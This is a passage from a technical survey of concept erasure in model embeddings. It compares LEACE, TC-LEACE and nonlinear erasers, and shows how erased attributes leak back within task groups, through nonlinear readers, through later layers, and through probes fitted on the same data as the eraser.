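He and colleagues propose dropping the global condition and keeping the within-group one. Their method, task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), changes only the projection P in LEACE's formula. P now projects onto the space spanned by c₀ and c₁ after whitening, so the edit removes at most two directions. Among linear edits that make Z linearly unreadable within both groups of the fitting data, TC-LEACE moves the vectors least. Fitting it requires labels for both W and Z, but applying it requires neither, because every vector goes through the same map.

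Eid, Slim and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure*, used a different method to reach the same condition. They trained networks to compress images or speech for transmission and fitted a separate LEACE projection for each value of the task label, refitting all of them every five passes through the training data. The receiver doesn't know the true label, so it predicts the label and applies the matching projection. If the prediction is wrong, the receiver applies the wrong projection, which can't happen with a single map.

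What TC-LEACE gives up follows from the law of total covariance. With c₀′ and c₁′ at zero, only the third term is left, which equals

Cov(h′, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) Cov(h′, W)

Anyone who can read the diagnosis from the embedding can still use it to guess who had a tube. A hospital that shares embeddings for diagnosis can accept this, since the recipient is supposed to learn the diagnosis. An employer may not be able to accept a similar leak. If W is qualification and the racial groups differ in how many candidates are qualified, TC-LEACE leaves that difference in the vectors, and interview rates may differ as a result. He et al. compare the global condition to demographic parity, which requires equal rates across groups, and the conditional one to equalised odds, which requires equal treatment of people with the same true outcome.

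The conflict does not matter for the CVs with different cues, because the employer has no reason to keep the kind of cue readable. With the kind of cue as W, TC-LEACE removes both shifts, which is the two-direction remedy. If Black candidates use African-American English more often than white candidates use a recognisable name, the kind of cue itself signals race, and TC-LEACE leaves that signal in place. Deleting a third direction, μ₁ − μ₀, makes all three terms zero.

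### Chest tubes among patients with the same diagnosis

He and colleagues applied both erasers to embeddings from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays, and tested them on patients whose images had not been used for any fitting. They measured leakage with the conditional AUROC, which is the chance that an attacker's score is higher for a patient with a tube than for a patient with the same diagnosis but no tube. The attacker knew the diagnosis and could use either logistic regression or a small neural network. The table gives AUROCs for finding the tube and for the authorised task of finding a collapsed lung.

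| Target and reader | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE would have passed a common check even though the attacker could still guess the tube from its embeddings within a diagnosis. The check compares the attacker with somebody who knows only the task label, here the diagnosis. Knowing the diagnosis alone gives an AUROC of ½ + β/2, or 0.886, for guessing the tube, while the attacker who saw only the LEACE embeddings reached 0.804. Within a diagnosis, the attacker reached 0.771, with a 95% interval of 0.744 to 0.797. He and colleagues had estimated that noise could produce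 0.578.

Eid and colleagues relied on a check of this kind. On photographs of faces, with smiling as the task and gender as the attribute, their attacker's accuracy was 0.548, below the 0.580 achievable from the task label alone. They took this to mean that the vectors revealed no more about gender than the task prediction did. The chest X-rays show that this doesn't follow, because global erasure can make an attacker worse at comparing patients with different diagnoses, which lowers the overall score, while the attacker still tells patients with the same diagnosis apart. Eid and colleagues use separate projections, which should prevent the linear part of such a leak, but comparing the attacker's accuracy with what the label allows can't confirm that they do.

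The same check would also misleadingly rank TC-LEACE below LEACE. An attacker who sees only the embeddings scores higher after TC-LEACE (0.857) than after LEACE (0.804) because TC-LEACE keeps the link through the diagnosis. Within a diagnosis, the attacker does almost equally well after either eraser.

The theory doesn't cover most of the leakage at 0.771, because detecting it took a neural network and neither eraser protects against nonlinear classifiers. Logistic regression reached only 0.606 after LEACE, partly because the eraser was fitted on other patients. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers directly on the released embeddings, logistic regression after LEACE reached 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among patients with one. After TC-LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. The linear leak that the proof predicts therefore exists in this case, but it is small.

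The effect on diagnosis is larger. LEACE lowered the linear probe's AUROC by 0.176, and 0.128 of that loss (73%) came from pairs of patients who differed in tube status. A version of the formula for the AUROC loss that allows for unequal separation had predicted 0.146 for these pairs, using only the unedited embeddings. The probe's AUROC for ranking treated collapsed lungs above images with neither a collapsed lung nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61. TC-LEACE cut the total loss to 0.042. It also had a higher AUROC than LEACE when no patient in the comparison had a tube (0.854 against 0.808), so its advantage doesn't come only from letting the probe use the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

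TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that linear models had lost, but it hid the tube no better on new patients. Logistic regression detected the tube slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE, but only among patients without a collapsed lung, where a direction in 768 dimensions was estimated from about 100 images with a tube. A neural network that predicts the diagnosis loses little accuracy with either eraser, so the choice between them matters mainly to recipients who use linear models.

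Two other encoders, DINOv2 and BiomedCLIP, gave similar results. After LEACE, the neural network found tubes within a diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.723 for DINOv2 and 0.731 for BiomedCLIP, and TC-LEACE again recovered about three quarters of the linear probe's loss.

He and colleagues also tested a method that other researchers had proposed for chest X-ray embeddings. It subtracts the mean difference from each vector according to the patient's own tube status, much as Oracle LEACE does. This raised the neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 on the unedited embeddings to 0.944 with RAD-DINO, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with BiomedCLIP. The overall mean difference between patients with and without tubes consists partly of the difference between sick and healthy lungs, so subtracting all of it moves patients with a tube away from other patients with the same diagnosis.

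### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

The hospital data contain only one pair of labels with a strong association. To vary the strength of the association, He and colleagues used CelebA, a dataset of 202,599 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. They chose 85 pairs of labels, with |β| from 0 to 0.684, and in each pair one label was the task and the other was the attribute. Smiling and high cheekbones had the strongest association. The embeddings came from four general-purpose image encoders, CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE.

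After LEACE, the conditional AUROC averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the encoder. Within groups, the edited embeddings kept 91.5% to 97.3% of the unedited embeddings' advantage over chance.

These numbers are higher than for the chest tubes, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of pooling. A neural network attacker did about as well without the task label, at 0.863 to 0.903. Overall and conditional AUROC differed by only about 0.003 on average, since most of the pairs are weakly associated. Nearly all of the leakage is nonlinear and would be present whether or not it was measured within groups. The linear part is much smaller and behaves as the theory predicts. With CLIP, logistic regression given the task label reached 0.579 on average and 0.619 for the most strongly associated third of the pairs.

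The formula for the damage from erasure, which uses only unedited embeddings, explained 92% to 96% of the variation between pairs in how much LEACE hurt the linear probe's comparisons across attribute groups. A hospital could therefore estimate this damage before choosing an eraser.

TC-LEACE helped only where the association was strong. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the loss in these comparisons. It made almost no difference in the middle third and was very slightly worse than LEACE in the bottom third, perhaps because it deletes up to two directions instead of one. He and colleagues had predicted an improvement over all 85 pairs, but this failed once they corrected for running twelve tests. Conditional leakage was 0.004 to 0.009 lower with TC-LEACE than with LEACE.

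### Surgeons and nurses

Linear leakage within groups can be far larger than in He and colleagues' data. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared erasers on four datasets:

- In Waterbirds, the task is to classify a bird, and the attribute is whether the background is land or water.
- In a part of Bias in Bios, the task is to distinguish surgeons from nurses, and the attribute is gender.
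- In a set of tweets, the task is to detect whether the author mentioned another user, and the attribute is dialect.
- In Jigsaw, a set of online comments, the task is to detect toxicity, and the attribute is whether the comment mentions gender or sexual orientation.

The task label and the attribute were paired in the same way in 88% to 95% of training examples. Pont and Garth compared only edits that left an ordinary linear probe for the attribute with a balanced accuracy below 55%. Balanced accuracy is the probe's accuracy on each attribute group, averaged over the groups, so 50% is chance. They then trained two new linear probes, one for each value of the task label, weighting both attribute groups equally. The table converts their results to balanced accuracy.

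| Dataset | Unedited | INLP | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.9% | 80.3% | 86.2% | 86.1% |
| Surgeons and nurses | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| Tweets | 80.9% | 67.2% | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| Jigsaw | 75.9% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

After LEACE, a single probe for surgeons and nurses together identifies gender at close to chance, but separate probes for each profession identify it almost perfectly. Profession alone can't explain this, because always guessing the more common gender in each profession would be right only 88% of the time. The 88.8% figure for INLP is harder to interpret because it is so close to that baseline.

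These probes are stronger than the logistic regression in the chest X-ray study. That regression received the diagnosis as an extra input but had to use the same direction in the embedding for both diagnoses. Two separate probes can use different directions, which helps when the remainders point in opposite directions, as in the pooled CVs. BERT's vectors also contain a strong trace of gender before erasure, and LEACE removes only one direction.

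Erasure harmed particular groups here too. On Waterbirds, LEACE lowered the overall accuracy of a refitted bird classifier only from 89.0% to 85.7%, but accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background fell from 56.5% to 13.7%. Worst-group accuracy fell from 78.8% to 59.5% for surgeons and nurses but rose on the tweets.

Pont and Garth propose a nonlinear transformation that separates the attribute from the task before erasure. With it, LEACE's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose to 74.5%. It also reduced leakage within groups on three of the datasets, most clearly on Jigsaw, where the probes' balanced accuracy fell from 66.7% to 55.1%. But among surgeons and nurses, the probes still identified gender with 97.9% balanced accuracy, so making the task easier to preserve does not by itself remove the attribute within each task group.

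### Classifiers with more than two answers

To recover the attribute from information left within the groups, a classifier must be able to tell the groups apart. An ordinary classifier trained on the edited vectors can do this if it has enough output classes.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) examines whether a linear classifier's predictions can reveal an attribute, such as gender, that no linear probe can read from the vectors. It proves that, under certain assumptions, they can't when the classifier has only two possible answers. Such a classifier answers "yes" when a linear score exceeds a threshold, so guessing gender from its answer amounts to using a linear probe on the vectors, and guardedness means that no such probe can succeed.

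The proof assumes guardedness against predictors that use a linear score to choose between two fixed confidence levels. A related result applies when the attribute groups are the same size. If no linear classifier predicts the attribute with accuracy more than ε above chance, the differences between the groups' shares of "yes" and "no" answers add up to at most 4ε. LEACE's guarantee covers convex losses and doesn't imply either the guardedness or the accuracy limit that these results assume, as the earlier example with one outlying CV showed.

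When a classifier has four possible answers, the protection can fail completely. Suppose the edited vectors form four equally common clusters, at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The first two contain only women and the last two only men. Both groups average (0, 0), so no linear probe beats a constant guess. The four-answer classifier computes a linear score for each answer and picks the highest. If the weights for each answer point towards a different cluster, the classifier's answer reveals the cluster and therefore the gender.

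The pooled CVs can have a noisy version of this layout. One coordinate shows whether the cue is a name or dialect, and another holds the remaining information about race, with opposite signs for the two cues. A model that sorts candidates into four job categories could in principle separate the four combinations of cue and race, so its choice of category would reveal race. A single yes-or-no decision based on a linear score could not reveal race in the same way.

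Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on Bias in Bios, after using RLACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors. For 15 pairs of professions, the predictions of ordinary two-way profession classifiers revealed little about gender. The researchers then trained classifiers specifically to reveal gender, using more than two possible answers that didn't correspond to professions. Four to eight answers were enough to recover gender almost perfectly. The experiment shows that such a classifier can exist after linear erasure, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary classifier with many professions would reveal about gender.

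## Nonlinear readers and later layers

Even an eraser fitted on the right cues, within the right groups, only equalises the groups' averages. Nonlinear readers can still use other differences between the groups. The layers after the edit are also nonlinear, so they can turn such a difference back into something a linear probe can read.

### Equal averages with different spreads

Suppose one coordinate of the CV vectors is normally distributed around 0 in both racial groups, with a standard deviation of 1 in one group and 3 in the other. The mean difference δ is zero, so LEACE doesn't change the coordinate, and a linear score has an AUROC of 0.50. The square of the coordinate has an AUROC of 0.80, because values far from 0 mostly come from the group with the wider spread.

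Small differences in spread between two classes add up over many coordinates. If a coordinate is normally distributed with the same mean in both classes but standard deviations of 1 and 1.2, its square separates the classes with an AUC of only 0.56. The sum of squares over 100 such independent coordinates has an AUC of 0.97.

Even if the groups have the same mean and variance, a nonlinear reader may still be able to tell them apart. Suppose one group is split evenly between −1 and +1. In the other, three quarters of the values are 0, an eighth are −2 and an eighth are +2. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, but checking whether a value is 1 or −1 identifies the group every time.

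Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much of an attribute each kind of edit removes. They erased three attributes from the vectors of 13 language models, for a total of 39 settings. The attributes were gender in Bias in Bios and two related to sycophancy and the safety of responses. After each erasure, they trained a new neural network to predict the attribute from the edited vectors. The table shows how far its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the larger group. Each figure is an average over the settings in which the edit lowered accuracy on another attribute, such as profession, by at most 3 percentage points.

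| Method | Points above the larger group's share | Settings within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 |
| LEACE and covariance matching | 8.9 | 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 |

Covariance matching deletes the two directions along which the groups' variances differ most. It halved the leakage that LEACE left, so the neural network had been getting much of its information about the groups from their difference in variance. The last two rows show results for nonlinear erasers.

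### How nonlinear erasers work

Adding nonlinear features to the vector and then erasing linearly protects only against readers that are linear in those features. With standard deviations of 1 and 3, for example, the extended vector (h, h²) has group averages of (0, 1) and (0, 9). A linear eraser can delete the second coordinate, after which no linear probe on the extended vector beats a constant guess. But h is still there, and squaring it recovers the deleted coordinate. It also isn't obvious what to put back into the model, because the edited vector (h, 0) has the form (h, h²) only when h = 0.

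Kernel methods extend this idea to a very large set of features without listing them. Ravfogel and others applied these methods to concept erasure in 2022, using adversarial training. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), such adversarial methods often erased concepts incompletely and could be unstable to train.

Obliviator, by Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, trains a neural network to produce new vectors that depend as little as possible on the attribute. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is high when inputs with similar vectors tend to share the attribute. For suitable definitions of similarity, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and the attribute are independent. After each round of training, Obliviator projects out the kernel features that best predict the attribute. Its output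 may have a different number of dimensions from the original vector, so researchers can't always insert it back into the model.

MANCE keeps the original length. Avitan and colleagues assume that the vectors a model produces for natural inputs lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. They expect an edit that stays near this surface to do less damage to other information. Each round works as follows:

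1. Train a small neural network to predict the attribute from the current vectors. To save time, MANCE retrains it only every eighth round.
2. For each vector, find the direction in which the network's prediction changes fastest.
3. Find the nearest unedited vectors and the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the step that lies along those directions.
4. Move the vector along what remains, by no more than a fixed fraction of its average distance to those neighbours.

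MANCE++ applies LEACE and covariance matching before the first round. A version that could move vectors anywhere in the space left 9.8 points of leakage at the 3-point limit, and stayed within the limit in only 30 settings. Avitan and colleagues credit the surface constraint for the difference. But the comparison doesn't isolate the constraint's effect, because that version also used one step size for every vector instead of adapting the step to each vector's neighbours.

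The figure of 0.0 is probably somewhat optimistic. For methods that work in rounds, Avitan and colleagues picked the round in which the probe came closest to chance on the same test data they report. In the language-model settings, the test set had 2,400 examples, so a probe's accuracy varies by about one point through sampling alone, and picking among many rounds favours those that came close to chance by luck. Obliviator's figure is also uncertain because the paper elsewhere lists it as staying within the limit in only 13 settings.

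Gender was hard to remove without hurting the prediction of profession. MANCE++ brought the gender probe to within half a point of chance for 3 of the 13 models when the loss in profession prediction was limited to 1 point, and for 12 when the limit was 5 points.

### Removing gender from biographies

Simai and colleagues instead train two small neural networks. An encoder turns each representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the representation from the code and the person's gender label. The training loss is the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code doesn't need to contain it, and the HSIC term penalises dependence on it. The code serves as the erased representation. The method needs no labels for the task it should preserve.

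Simai and colleagues prove that if the decoder reconstructs every vector perfectly and the code is independent of the attribute, the code keeps all the other information in the vector. They acknowledge that training is not guaranteed to make the code independent of the attribute. The proof also assumes that the information to be kept is independent of the attribute, but profession and gender, for example, are not independent.

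On BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios, a neural network predicted gender from the codes with about 56% accuracy, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". Before the edit, gender could be predicted almost perfectly. Another network predicted profession from the codes with about 74% accuracy, down from 80.5% before the edit. At similar gender accuracy, two versions of Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56% and 61%. These figures come from the best of five training runs. The method left more gender information in a LLaMA model's vectors, where gender accuracy was about 63% and profession accuracy about 81%.

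Part of the loss in profession accuracy comes from the goal of full independence from gender, which would require a classifier to predict "nurse" equally often for women and men, although most nurses in the data are women. The probes also predict gender across all professions together, so they don't measure how much gender information remains within a profession.

### Why failed probes are not a proof

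One neural network may miss information that another kind of classifier would find, so Simai and colleagues trained three more kinds of reader from scratch on the erased BERT vectors: a four-layer neural network, a kernel support vector machine, and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input according to the most similar training examples. They did the same for two sets of tweets, where the erased attribute was the author's dialect. The table shows how accurately each reader identified the erased attribute.

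| Reader | Biographies, gender | Tweets labelled for mentions, dialect | Tweets labelled for sentiment, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always naming the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the biographies, all three readers came within 0.6 to 3.1 points of the majority rate, and the same kinds of reader predicted profession with 73% to 75% accuracy. This is much stronger evidence of removal than a failed linear probe. But the best reader varied between datasets. On the tweets labelled for mentions, the nearest-neighbour classifier was 7.2 points above the majority rate and the neural network only 2.8, so a researcher who tried only the neural network would have reported less than half the leak.

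Accuracy can also fail to reveal remaining information when one group is larger. Suppose that, given the code, the chance that a tweet is in Standard American English is 55% for half the tweets and 71% for the other half. The best guess is Standard American English every time, so accuracy would be 63% with or without the code. The AUROC would be 0.59, above the chance level of 0.5.

Simai and colleagues also tested for dependence without training a classifier. They computed the HSIC between codes and dialect on held-out tweets, then recomputed it 500 times with the dialect labels shuffled. If the real value was higher than about 95% of the shuffled ones, they rejected independence. They repeated this on 20 separate samples, so they would expect about one rejection by chance if the codes were independent of dialect.

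With 1,000 tweets per sample, Simai and colleagues never rejected independence. With 2,000, they rejected it in 4 of 20 samples on each dataset. With 5,000, they rejected it in 13 of the samples labelled for mentions and 10 of those labelled for sentiment. So the codes contain information about dialect, even on the sentiment data, where no reader had beaten the majority rate by more than one point. The remaining dependence is weak, since HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67 and the test detected it only with thousands of tweets. They don't report this test for the biographies.

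A larger sample or a different reader can therefore overturn a negative result. A proof that the attribute is unrecoverable would have to cover every possible reader on the whole population of inputs, and neither MANCE nor the encoder method provides one. Avitan and colleagues likewise describe their leakage figures as measurements under a fixed probe procedure, which cannot give that guarantee.

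### How later layers bring an attribute back

A nonlinear eraser can be hard to use inside a running model. Simai and colleagues tried to make the language model Qwen2.5-7B write less toxic text by replacing its final-layer vectors with their decoder's output at every generation step. The text became unusable, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 3.44 to 2,807. Encoding and decoding the vectors without changing anything did similar damage, so the cause was reconstruction error. They got usable text by adding only the decoder's change to the original vector.

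They edited the final layer because attention in later layers partly undoes an earlier edit by bringing in information from other token positions. Suppose an eraser clears race from the vector at the last token of a CV but leaves the name's vector alone, with +1 or −1 in its race coordinate. If the next layer's attention gives the name a weight of 0.2, the last token's race coordinate becomes +0.2 or −0.2. Without noise, race can be read from the sign as accurately as before the edit.

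Editing every token prevents this copying, but the next layer can still compute the attribute from a nonlinear trace. In the earlier example, one group sits at 0 and the other at −1 or +1. Many networks contain units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If one such unit receives h and another receives −h, their outputs sum to the absolute value of h, which is 0 for one group and 1 for the other. A linear probe can therefore separate the groups perfectly after this layer, even though it fails before it.

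An eraser fitted on averages over tokens can also miss information that attention later exposes. Suppose an input has two tokens, with y in one and −y in the other. Their average is always 0, so the eraser has nothing to remove. If attention then weights the tokens at 0.75 and 0.25, the result is y/2, which reveals y.

### Galaxies that regained their size

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) tested how long an erasure lasts. The model, AION-1, has 12 blocks, each with an attention step followed by a small neural network. Its input is nine tokens for a galaxy's brightness and the dust in front of the galaxy, plus 576 tokens for parts of the galaxy's image. The researchers used the model to predict redshift, which indicates a galaxy's distance.

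They erased spatial extent, measured by how much of a galaxy's light falls outside a small circular aperture. They fitted LEACE after the first block, on the average of each galaxy's token vectors, and applied it to every token. At each later stage, they trained new linear probes on the averaged vectors and tested them on 13,551 other galaxies. The table gives R², the share of the variation that a probe explains.

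| Stage | Extent, unedited | Extent, erased | Redshift, unedited | Redshift, erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 0.903 | 0.000 | 0.820 | 0.715 |
| After block 2's attention | 0.912 | 0.909 | 0.823 | 0.817 |
| End of the encoder | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.918 | 0.865 |

Extent went from unreadable to almost fully readable in a single attention step. The eraser had met its guarantee, but that guarantee covered only the averaged vector, not the individual tokens. Attention may have recovered extent by weighting the tokens unequally, as in the example with y and −y. It may also have computed extent again from the image. In the unedited model, block 1's attention had raised R² for extent from 0.577 to 0.892, so one attention step can do most of that computation. The study doesn't establish whether the model recomputed the old representation or formed a different one.

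The erasure still had a lasting effect. The gap between the redshift probe's score and its unedited level almost closed after block 2's attention, then widened again and ended at 0.054. With an eraser fitted to shuffled extent values, the final gap was only 0.011. Although extent had become almost fully readable again, later blocks may depend on finding it in the original direction, where it is no longer available.

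Extent was also encoded more than once within a single layer. Each block's attention has 12 heads that work in parallel. In block 1, the head whose output best predicted extent reached an R² of 0.767, and a probe on the other eleven reached 0.771. Switching off the best head hardly changed the redshift predictions.

### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing is meant to address this problem by fitting a new eraser at each layer in turn. In the astronomy model, it would fit an eraser after block 2 to remove the extent that had reappeared, then another after each later block.

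*LEACE* gives a reason to think linear erasers might be enough to keep later layers from using the attribute. Research suggests that neural networks encode many properties in linear subspaces, in which case later layers may make little use of nonlinear traces. But the computation between two erasers is nonlinear. In the absolute value example, a layer can compute the attribute, use it to change another coordinate, and pass that coordinate on before the next eraser acts. That eraser removes only what is still linearly readable when the vector reaches it.

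In the earlier result for parts of speech, scrubbing made LLaMA 7B much worse at predicting text but still better than guessing by word frequencies. The model may be able to predict text fairly well without parts of speech, or it may have used nonlinear traces of them. The loss alone can't distinguish these explanations.

### Encoders that keep training

If the model continues training after the eraser is fitted, it can learn to encode the attribute in a direction that the eraser doesn't remove. Suppose an encoder produces (ay, by), where y is the attribute and a and b are learned weights, and a fixed eraser deletes the first coordinate. The task classifier then sees only by. If y helps with the task, training will increase b, even from zero, and y will become readable from the second coordinate.

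Eid and colleagues refit their erasers during training because, they argue, an encoder could route private information around a frozen eraser. They did not measure this happening. They compared refitting with fitting the erasers once, after training. On photographs of faces, the system with refitted erasers recognised smiles with 86.3% accuracy, compared with 60.7% when the erasers were fitted afterwards. On a second face dataset, where the task was to recognise gender and the attribute to be erased was race, the figures were 75.6% and 52.7%.

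The gain was therefore in usefulness. A linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from the smile data was slightly higher after refitting, at 53.8% compared with 50.2%, as expected, because the other erasers were fitted to the final encoder. A nonlinear attacker's accuracy was 55.3% both with the full system and with every privacy component, including the erasers, switched off. The low leakage in this experiment may be due more to how strongly the system compresses its vectors than to erasure.

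Further training can also make an attribute harder to read. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (*Hidden, Not Deleted*, 2026) studied small networks that compress 16 independent features into four numbers and then reconstruct them. They suppressed the output for one feature, then trained 30 such networks to reconstruct only the other 15. The suppressed feature did not help with that task and interfered with the other outputs, so training shrank its weight in the encoder from 0.2 to 0.0025. When they set the feature to zero in the inputs during this training, its weight did not change.

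The suppression lowered a linear probe's AUROC from 0.87 to 0.51, which would look like a successful erasure to anyone who checked with that probe, although no eraser was used. A more flexible classifier built from decision trees still reached 0.72, down from 0.93 before the suppression. The remaining trace was faint. Adding random noise a tenth as large as the typical original vector entry lowered the trees' AUROC to 0.51, whereas the same noise had lowered it only to 0.92 before the suppression.

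## When the eraser and the probe that checks it share data

The usual check on an eraser is to train a new linear probe on the edited vectors and see whether it beats chance. If that probe learns from the same CVs used to fit the eraser, it fails even if race is still readable in other CVs. He et al. found an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance, on the fitting data for all 85 pairs of facial attributes with every encoder. On photographs of other people, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554.

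Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) point out in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that earlier erasure studies, including the one that introduced LEACE, often fit the eraser and train the probe on the same data.

### Why the probe has to fail

δ is the difference between the group averages over all CVs of a certain kind, and δ̂ is the same difference in the researcher's sample. LEACE can only use δ̂. It makes the group averages equal in the sample, so a linear probe trained on that sample has to fail, whatever δ is.

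The same thing happens if there is nothing to erase. Suppose a researcher labels 1,000 CVs by tossing a coin. With 768 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost certainly learn these labels perfectly, because it usually can when there are fewer than twice as many examples as dimensions. After LEACE, the same classifier can no longer separate the 1,000 CVs, because a score that ranked every "heads" above every "tails" would have a higher average for heads, and LEACE has made the averages equal.

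*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) proposes checking a flexible probe's accuracy on its own training data, and argues that failure to overfit is stronger evidence of erasure than low accuracy on test data. This reasoning is sound if the eraser was not fitted on the probe's training data. If it was, even a probe flexible enough to memorise random labels may fail to fit that data.

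### How much the eraser misses

Suppose that each of d coordinates varies independently within each group, with a variance of 1, and that the fitting sample has n CVs, half from each group. (If both groups have the same covariance matrix, an invertible linear map puts any data into this form without changing what a linear reader can recover.)

1. Each group's average comes from n/2 vectors, so it has a sampling variance of 2/n in each coordinate. The difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/n.
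2. Over d coordinates, the error in the estimate, δ̂ − δ, has a squared length of about 4d/n.
3. The eraser deletes the direction of δ̂. Since δ equals δ̂ minus the error, what survives of δ is the reversed error, without its component along δ̂.
4. If δ is long compared with the error, that component is only about one part in d. The squared mean difference left on new data is therefore about 4(d − 1)/n, or roughly 4d/n.

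The remainder does not depend on the strength of the original signal, so two attributes that were both easy to read leave the same remainder. An ideal linear reader, which uses the exact direction of the remainder, has an AUROC of Φ(√(2d/n)) on new CVs. For d = 768, this is 0.73 with n = 4,000 fitting CVs and 0.58 with n = 40,000.

He and colleagues give the same estimate for groups of unequal size. If a share p of the sample has the attribute, the squared remainder is about (d − 1)/(np(1 − p)), which equals 4(d − 1)/n when p is one half. The remainder is larger for rare attributes. At p = 0.07, close to the share of their X-rays that show chest tubes, the squared remainder is almost four times as large as for a balanced attribute.

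They treat the resulting AUROC as a rough upper limit, because a real attacker must estimate the direction of the remainder from data. Suppose the attacker trains on m other CVs and uses the mean difference in that sample as the probe's direction. This estimate has its own error, with a squared length of 4d/m. If R is the squared remainder that the eraser left, the AUROC is

Φ(R / √(2(R + 4d/m)))

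The table gives the results for d = 768.

| CVs used to fit the eraser | Ideal linear reader | Probe trained on 40,000 CVs | Probe trained on 4,000 CVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| 400,000 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Even a probe trained on separate data can understate the leak. The researcher measures 0.52 after fitting the eraser on 40,000 CVs and training the probe on 4,000, but someone who trained a probe on far more labelled CVs could approach 0.58.

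The figures for photographs are about as large as this calculation suggests. He and colleagues fitted each eraser on roughly 93,000 images. With that many images, the upper limit is 0.55 for a balanced attribute and higher for rarer ones.

### An experiment on Llama-2

An informal experiment from 2023 tested the effect of changing only the probe's training data. The experimenters used pairs of short scenarios, one more pleasant than the other, to look for a pleasantness direction in the vectors of the language model Llama-2-7b-chat. They split about 13,700 training pairs in half. They found the direction with one half, deleted it from the vectors, and trained a new linear classifier on the other half. They tested the classifier on about 4,800 further pairs.

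Before the deletion, the best linear classifier identified the more pleasant scenario about 83% of the time. After either LEACE or deletion of the mean difference, a classifier trained on the half of the data used to fit the removal scored about 50%, but one trained on the other half scored above 50%. The experimenters compared this to overfitting, because the edit had hidden the attribute in the examples it was fitted on but not in others from the same dataset.

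The calculation above predicts a substantial leak here. Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions and the removal half had about 6,850 pairs, so 4d/n is 2.4. An accuracy of 83% corresponds to a squared mean difference of about 3.6 for normally distributed groups, so δ is not much longer than the error. In such cases, the squared remainder is about

1 / (1/|δ|² + n/(4d))

which comes to 1.4. An ideal linear reader could still be right about 73% of the time, and a trained classifier would do less well than that.

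The experimenters also suggested that the new classifier's accuracy on its own training half gives an upper bound on how much information remains. The bound is valid but nearly useless here, because with 6,850 pairs, fewer than twice the 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier could fit random labels.

### Larger leaks than sampling error explains

Naowarat and colleagues used three separate datasets, one to fit the eraser, one to train linear probes and one to test them. They edited BERT's vectors for Bias in Bios and the vectors of HuBERT, a speech model. They erased either the speech sound or the speaker's identity from HuBERT's vectors. The table shows how accurately the probes identified the erased attribute.

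| Attribute and model | Always naming the most common value | Unedited | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, BERT | 53.5% | 99.1% | 58.6% |
| Gender, BERT fine-tuned on professions | 53.5% | 96.1% | 68.5% |
| Speech sound, HuBERT | 7.8% | 87.8% | 29.6% |
| Speaker, HuBERT | 2.7% | 79.9% | 54.4% |

When they fitted the speaker eraser on the probe's own training data, accuracy was 2.7%, exactly the chance level.

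The speaker result is an extreme case because none of the 40 speakers in the eraser's data appeared in the probe's data. Data on some people's voices contains no information about what distinguishes other people's. Fitting the eraser on 1,172 speakers and deleting the same number of directions, 40, lowered the probe's accuracy to 39.7%. Deleting 500 of the 768 directions lowered it to 6.9% but raised the error rate for recognising speech sounds from 12.2% to 17.1%. Deleting 700 made speakers almost unreadable, with probe accuracy at 3.7%, but raised the speech-sound error rate to 36.6%.

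The result for speech sounds is more surprising, since the same 39 sounds occurred in all three sets. HuBERT produces about 900,000 vectors from five hours of speech, and 4d/n would be tiny if these were independent, but they came from only 40 people. The average for each sound includes the peculiarities of those 40 voices, which more recordings of the same people would not remove.

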